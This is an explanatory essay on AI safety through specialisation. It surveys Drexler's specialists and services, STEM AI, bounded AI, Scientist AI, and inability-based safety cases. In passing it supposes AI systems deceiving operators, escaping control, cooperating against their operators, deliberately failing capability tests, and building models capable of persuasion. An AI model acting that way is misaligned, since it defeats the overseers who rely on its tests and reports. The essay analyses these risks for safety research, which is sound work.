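An AI can make up for mediocre skill by making many attempts, since it can run many copies of itself in parallel. If a clumsy message persuades one person in a thousand, sending it to 5,000 people has a 99% chance of persuading at least one of them. An AI whose skill is "well below par-human" may therefore still be able to complete a task that needs only one success.

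If a system would need several competences at once to cause harm, that requirement gives less protection when they all depend on one general ability. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a system can't influence people, 90% sure that it can't break into computers and 90% sure that it can't acquire money. If the three possible errors are independent, the chance that the system can do all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if a single general ability underlies all three, the chance is about 10%. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) raises the same question about safeguards in general, since some multiply each other's protection while others share a weakness and fail together.

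### Drexler's specialists and services

Drexler's 2015 report starts from a difficult case, in which AI can already improve itself and nobody understands how it works. He suggests having this AI write the shortest program that can still pass demanding tests of learning ability. Compression would remove facts and vocabulary, which take up space and which the program can learn later, leaving a program that learns very well but knows almost nothing.

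Developers would then teach each copy one specialty, using only material they had selected and recorded. After every task, they would restore the copy to a saved state so that it didn't accumulate knowledge from its work. They could also compress each trained copy again to remove its ability to learn.

Drexler argues that even a brilliant learner can't work out facts that depend on historical accident. It couldn't guess the contents of an English dictionary, or even know whether to guess at English, Chinese or Klingon. But he accepts that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from everyday information about the world.

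In his main example, an engineering system consists of several specialised parts. One talks to the user and makes sketches, another turns the request into physical specifications, and others generate designs and test them in simulation. The part that designs an aircraft receives only specifications, so it doesn't need to learn a human language.

This design restricts information but leaves the ability to learn fully general unless developers remove it afterwards, so it is an extreme test of whether withholding data is enough. A system built to learn quickly would need very little effort to relearn any field, and a single leaked library could make it a generalist. Drexler also warns that a combination of safe specialists could recover the unrestricted abilities the design was meant to avoid.

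His 2019 report applies the idea to the whole economy. Separate AI services would translate, design and plan, and some would develop new services. Together the services could do almost anything, though no single one would need to. He is less strict here about what each service knows. A translation service benefits from broad knowledge of the world, and he thinks it can be safe as long as it only translates.

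Drexler also expected little practical reason to build general agents. He doubted that training a single system on radically different tasks would bring a compelling advantage, since researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. GPT-3 appeared the following year, and general models have since overtaken specialists in programming and much of mathematics. His prediction about what would be worth building looks wrong, at least for text and code. Whether a world of limited services would have been safer is a separate question.

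### An AI that has never studied people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. The aim is to keep the system from learning about people, because without a model of human behaviour it would be much worse at tricking its operators.

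Apart from its ignorance of people, the system stays general, including in planning and all the natural sciences. Hubinger doesn't claim that its goals would be good. He thinks the most capable versions would probably have reasons to come into conflict with humans, and hopes that training can keep the system from becoming that capable. Its ignorance of people might also help prevent this, because a model that learns to simulate agents may be more likely to become an agent itself.

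He identifies a serious gap in the design. A model limited to scientific reasoning could still build other models as part of its work, and those might reason about people. For example, an AI scientist with access to a large computer could build a model capable of persuasion without learning persuasion itself.

Nobody has trained a STEM AI at the scale he had in mind, so the case for it rests on argument. The boundary between scientific knowledge and knowledge of people would also be hard to draw in biology. A system with enough knowledge of the human brain to treat depression would also have some knowledge of human behaviour, even if its training data included no conversations.

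### The zone between useful and dangerous

Mateusz's essay on bounded AI treats every possible capability profile as a point in a space with one dimension for each competence. Some profiles are too weak to provide much benefit, and others combine enough competences to be catastrophically dangerous. Between them there may be what he calls the "Goldilocks Zone", where a system is useful but can't take control.

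The zone is empty for any job where an AI can't become useful in one competence without becoming dangerous in another. Mateusz leaves open whether the zone exists at all, but offers AlphaFold as an early sign that it does.

He lists what each proposed system must and must not be able to do. Besides the drug-laboratory assistant, his examples include a programming agent and a surgical robot. The programming agent must be able to write and test software but must be unable to copy itself elsewhere, improve itself or insert hidden weaknesses. The surgical robot must be able to plan operations within limits that doctors set, but must not understand its practice simulation well enough to exploit flaws in it.

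The list for the programming agent is probably impossible to satisfy. A programmer who can recognise and repair a security weakness also knows how to create one, and Kimi lost little of its hacking skill when Moonshot removed security material. The surgical list is more realistic, because operating on a knee requires hardly any of the knowledge that would help a system escape. A developer can limit what both systems can reach by keeping them away from other computers, but this doesn't reduce their abilities.

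Mateusz therefore also requires that people be able to notice harm from a system near the dangerous edge and stop the system in time. He would have developers state how large its effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, inside and outside its domain. The weaker the evidence about a system's competence, the more its operators should rely on being able to stop it. But anyone who relies on watching a system to know when to stop it also assumes that it can't deceive them.

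One of the stranger proposals Mateusz collects is to translate a scientific library into Sumerian and train the AI scientist only on that. A weaker system would translate its answers into English only if they concerned medicine. The scientist might still know a good deal about people, but it would have to trick the translator before it could trick anyone else. If it escaped, unexplained Sumerian on the internet would be a clue that it had. Mateusz doubts that the proposal is entirely serious.

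### Limiting autonomy or goals instead

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the essay Keep the Future Human, thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy, and AlphaFold has a kind of intelligence, but each lacks the other two. A self-driving car better than any human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but it would pose almost no risk of a takeover because it could only drive. AI safety researchers at international meetings in Singapore in 2025 and 2026 adopted this scheme and proposed research on limiting each property.

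Under Aguirre's scheme, specialisation is one of three ways to make a system safer. A developer who can't make an AI chemist narrow could make it less autonomous, for instance by having people carry out every step. The scheme is easier to apply to a lawnmower than to an AI scientist, which might be general across the natural sciences and weak at everything else. "Generality" is too coarse a measure for such a system, so one needs a full profile of its abilities across fields.

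Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge but no lasting goals, whereas a specialist's developer would limit the system's knowledge. One part of the Scientist AI would generate possible explanations of the available data. The other would take a question and a candidate answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The system could act only by giving probabilities.

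The argument for Scientist AI resembles the argument from missing competences, but it concerns intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. An AI needs all three to become dangerous by itself, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of takeover. Scientist AI removes the goals and also restricts the ability to act, in case either measure fails.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a narrow agent, built by training on limited data or by distilling a general model, might be safe enough to use if its limits made the risk of losing control sufficiently small. Some risk would remain, because several narrow agents could cooperate against their operators. The paper also recommends restricting what a narrow agent can do, for instance to operating one piece of laboratory equipment, and using a Scientist AI to check its proposed actions.

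A user could turn a Scientist AI into a general agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do next and carrying out the answers. Doing the same with a protein specialist would yield only an agent that knows about proteins. But the protein specialist can't warn anyone that its product would poison a river or break a law, whereas a system with broad knowledge could. A Scientist AI could therefore complement a specialist well, provided that users can't use it for other things. Nobody has yet shown that the full design works as intended.

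| Design | What it limits | What it leaves general | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled specialists (Drexler) | Information | The ability to learn, unless developers remove it | New data can quickly broaden them |
| AI services (Drexler) | The task of each service | The whole collection | Services can build or combine into a general agent |
| STEM AI (Hubinger) | Knowledge of people | Science, engineering and planning | It could build other models |
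| Bounded AI (Mateusz) | Competences that are dangerous in combination | Whatever the job requires | Some jobs require the dangerous competences |
| Aguirre's scheme | Autonomy, generality or intelligence | The other properties | Generality is hard to grade in a scientist |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Goals and the ability to act | Knowledge | A user can turn it into an agent |

### When one science is enough

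Someone who wants to start an epidemic can already carry out physical tasks and can probably lie to a supplier, but usually lacks expertise in biology. An AI specialised in biology could provide that expertise without any competence in planning, persuasion or hacking.

The argument that an AI is safer because it lacks some competences covers only what the AI can do alone. When a person misuses the AI, that person supplies the missing competences. Removing the AI's goals doesn't prevent misuse either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists the design of biological weapons among the possible misuses of a Scientist AI, which is designed to have no goals of its own.

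Defenders of specialised systems can reply that a general model with the same knowledge of biology is at least as dangerous, since it can also help with planning, purchases and deception. Developers can also narrow the domain, for example by building a system that designs industrial enzymes and knows nothing about viruses. Researchers have already built a protein model without viral data, although retraining can undo this limit. If a system stays on the developer's own computers, a second AI can estimate the risk of each request and block those above a set threshold. This doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, and the researchers who proposed it stress that preventing misuse also requires laws and treaties.

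A biology system might conceivably also cause a disaster on its own initiative. It could design a drug with a delayed, lethal effect without understanding human psychology, because the effect depends on human bodies. People would have to make the drug and give it to patients, but they would do so willingly if they trusted the system. The system could also produce such a drug without any bad intention, if it searched for whatever scored best on a flawed test. Mateusz suggests favouring drugs similar to ones already tested, having a trusted outsider approve each experiment, and running full trials with particular attention to long-term effects. These precautions are ordinary in medicine, and they matter even if the system is completely incompetent in other fields.

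### Fields that are dangerous wherever they are useful

Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that bring great benefits in it are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. He considers such domains common and counts medical research and psychotherapy among them. Few people would want to run a dangerous system that is useless, so the trouble comes from dangerous systems that are also very useful. Their benefits tempt people to believe that the safeguards are good enough.

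AI research is probably the worst science for a specialised system to be expert in, because a system that lacks skill at persuasion can still build another system that has it. Human psychology is also a poor choice. Therapists and manipulators both need to predict what a person will feel and do after hearing a particular sentence, so a psychology specialist would itself have one of the skills that developers of other specialists try to keep out.

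Many researchers hope that AI will help them make later AI systems safe. That work requires expertise in AI and some understanding of what people want, so a system that excludes both fields would be poorly suited to it. Hubinger concludes that STEM AI can't do this work, and worries that such a system could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any safer. Mateusz also rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, arguing that we don't yet understand it well enough to set limits, but would allow AI to do subtasks whose results people can check.

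A specialist in formal proof may be the best of these helpers. It could prove that a piece of software has a precisely stated property, and an ordinary proof checker could confirm the proof. People would still have to decide which property makes an AI safe, which is often the hardest part.

### What do the limits cost?

A safe specialised system does not restrain a dangerous general system that someone else builds. Specialised systems will make the world safer only if most developers with the resources to build general ones prefer specialised ones or accept rules that require them, which depends partly on cost.

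There are good reasons for a specialist to be cheaper. Drexler argues that competition discourages developers from paying for abilities that a task doesn't require. A small model also takes less computation for each answer, which matters in work such as screening molecules. But a specialist has a cost of its own that users of an existing general model avoid. If it costs F to build and s per answer, and a general model costs g per answer, the specialist saves money only after more than

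F / (g − s)

answers. With invented figures of $2 million to build it, 0.2 cents per answer from the specialist and 2 cents from the general model, that is about 111 million answers. A company that screens molecules might reach this number, but a small laboratory asking questions about its experiments never would. If the general model's price falls to 1 cent, the specialist needs 250 million answers to pay for itself.

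Recent evidence on the drawbacks of limiting a system is mixed in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for weapons biology took few resources and had no visible side effects on short tests, and Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro despite a competitive market. But a general model overtook OpenAI's specialist programming model within months. These examples suggest that developers lose little by leaving out one dangerous subject, but much more by leaving out nearly everything.

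The strongest commercial pressure may come from people who want work done without supervision. Mateusz notes that in many fields autonomous agents are far more useful than systems that only advise, so their owners have a reason to bend any rule against them. Drexler considers systems that can find any legal or illegal way of earning money a particularly difficult problem. An owner who only wants money would pay for such a system, since a narrow one can't do this.

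Specialised systems may still be profitable enough to attract investment. Hubinger thinks that advances in areas such as protein folding and nanotechnology could be worth more than those from any other kind of advanced AI. If so, a company could earn a great deal from a science system that knows nothing about people. But a company that voluntarily sells only such a system may lose customers to one that offers the same science along with everything else. A reader of the bounded AI essay argued that convincing the leading companies isn't enough, since many others will soon be able to build powerful systems. Regulation could change the incentives, for example by requiring systems in high-risk fields to have stated limits on their competence.

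### How could a developer convince a regulator?

Such a requirement would be useful only if a developer could show that a system lacks a competence. Companies in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this kind of demonstration. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements as claims, evidence and arguments. For example, the claim might be that a system can't break into a bank's computers, the evidence might be test results, and the argument would explain why those results support the claim.

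An inability argument is a safety case that rests on what a system can't do. Under the strict definition in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), the system must be unable to do the harmful tasks even if nobody tries to prevent it. Refusals and guards that block the system's answers therefore don't count. The developer can argue either that the system couldn't pursue a hidden plan or that it couldn't do serious harm even if it had one.

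*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard steps. Here they are for a protein-design system whose developer claims that it can't manipulate people:

| What the developer has to show | Possible evidence for the protein system |
|---|---|
| Testers have listed the ways in which it could cause unacceptable harm without restrictions | A list that includes deceiving staff and misleading reviewers |
| Each way requires some easier task that testers can safely try | Persuading a volunteer to reveal a harmless password |
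| The system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them | Results from a fine-tuned copy, with the data and computation used |
| The fine-tuning would have revealed the skill if it were there | The same procedure succeeds on a model known to have the skill |
| The system will stay incapable while in use | Frozen parameters, closed inputs and new tests after every change |
| The testers are as good at finding harmful strategies as its users and the system itself | Independent experts who try to add to the list |

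The third row is a direct test of confinement. The regulator has to decide whether anyone likely to obtain the system could afford to train it more than the testers did.

A developer that trained a specialist from scratch can give a regulator better evidence than test results. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that an argument that a system lacks a capability could in theory rest on understanding the system instead of testing it. A complete record of a protein model's training data would show that the model had never processed a sentence, and a failed persuasion test would add little to that. The developer of a general model fine-tuned on proteins has no such evidence and must rely on tests that a capable system might fail deliberately.

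*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case, an argument that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, for a general system that many people can use freely. It lists these capabilities as "red lines" and calls for separate evidence that the system lacks each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops one such claim in detail, for cyberattacks. In 2024, most developers' claims that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe rested mainly on inability. Inability has become much harder to argue for general models that solve four out of five hacking tasks, but the argument could still work for a specialised system.

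Autonomy weakens the case that a specialised system is safe, even if the system's skills stay the same. A sufficiently autonomous system could obtain tools it wasn't given, so a developer couldn't rule out an attack on a power station just because the system has no access to the necessary tools. The developer of a laboratory agent would have to show that it can't get such tools, as well as that it doesn't have them now.

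Lee and colleagues also point out that a safety case in traditional engineering stays largely valid until someone changes the design, but many AI products depend on a general model that another company owns and can update without telling the product's developer. A chemistry assistant that passed every test in March could be running on a different model in April. Lee and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check each safety case and that a public or shared registry keep the approved versions, so that regulators can see which system a case describes. Keeping a safety case up to date is much simpler for a specialist model that its owner trained from scratch, because the model changes only when the owner changes it.
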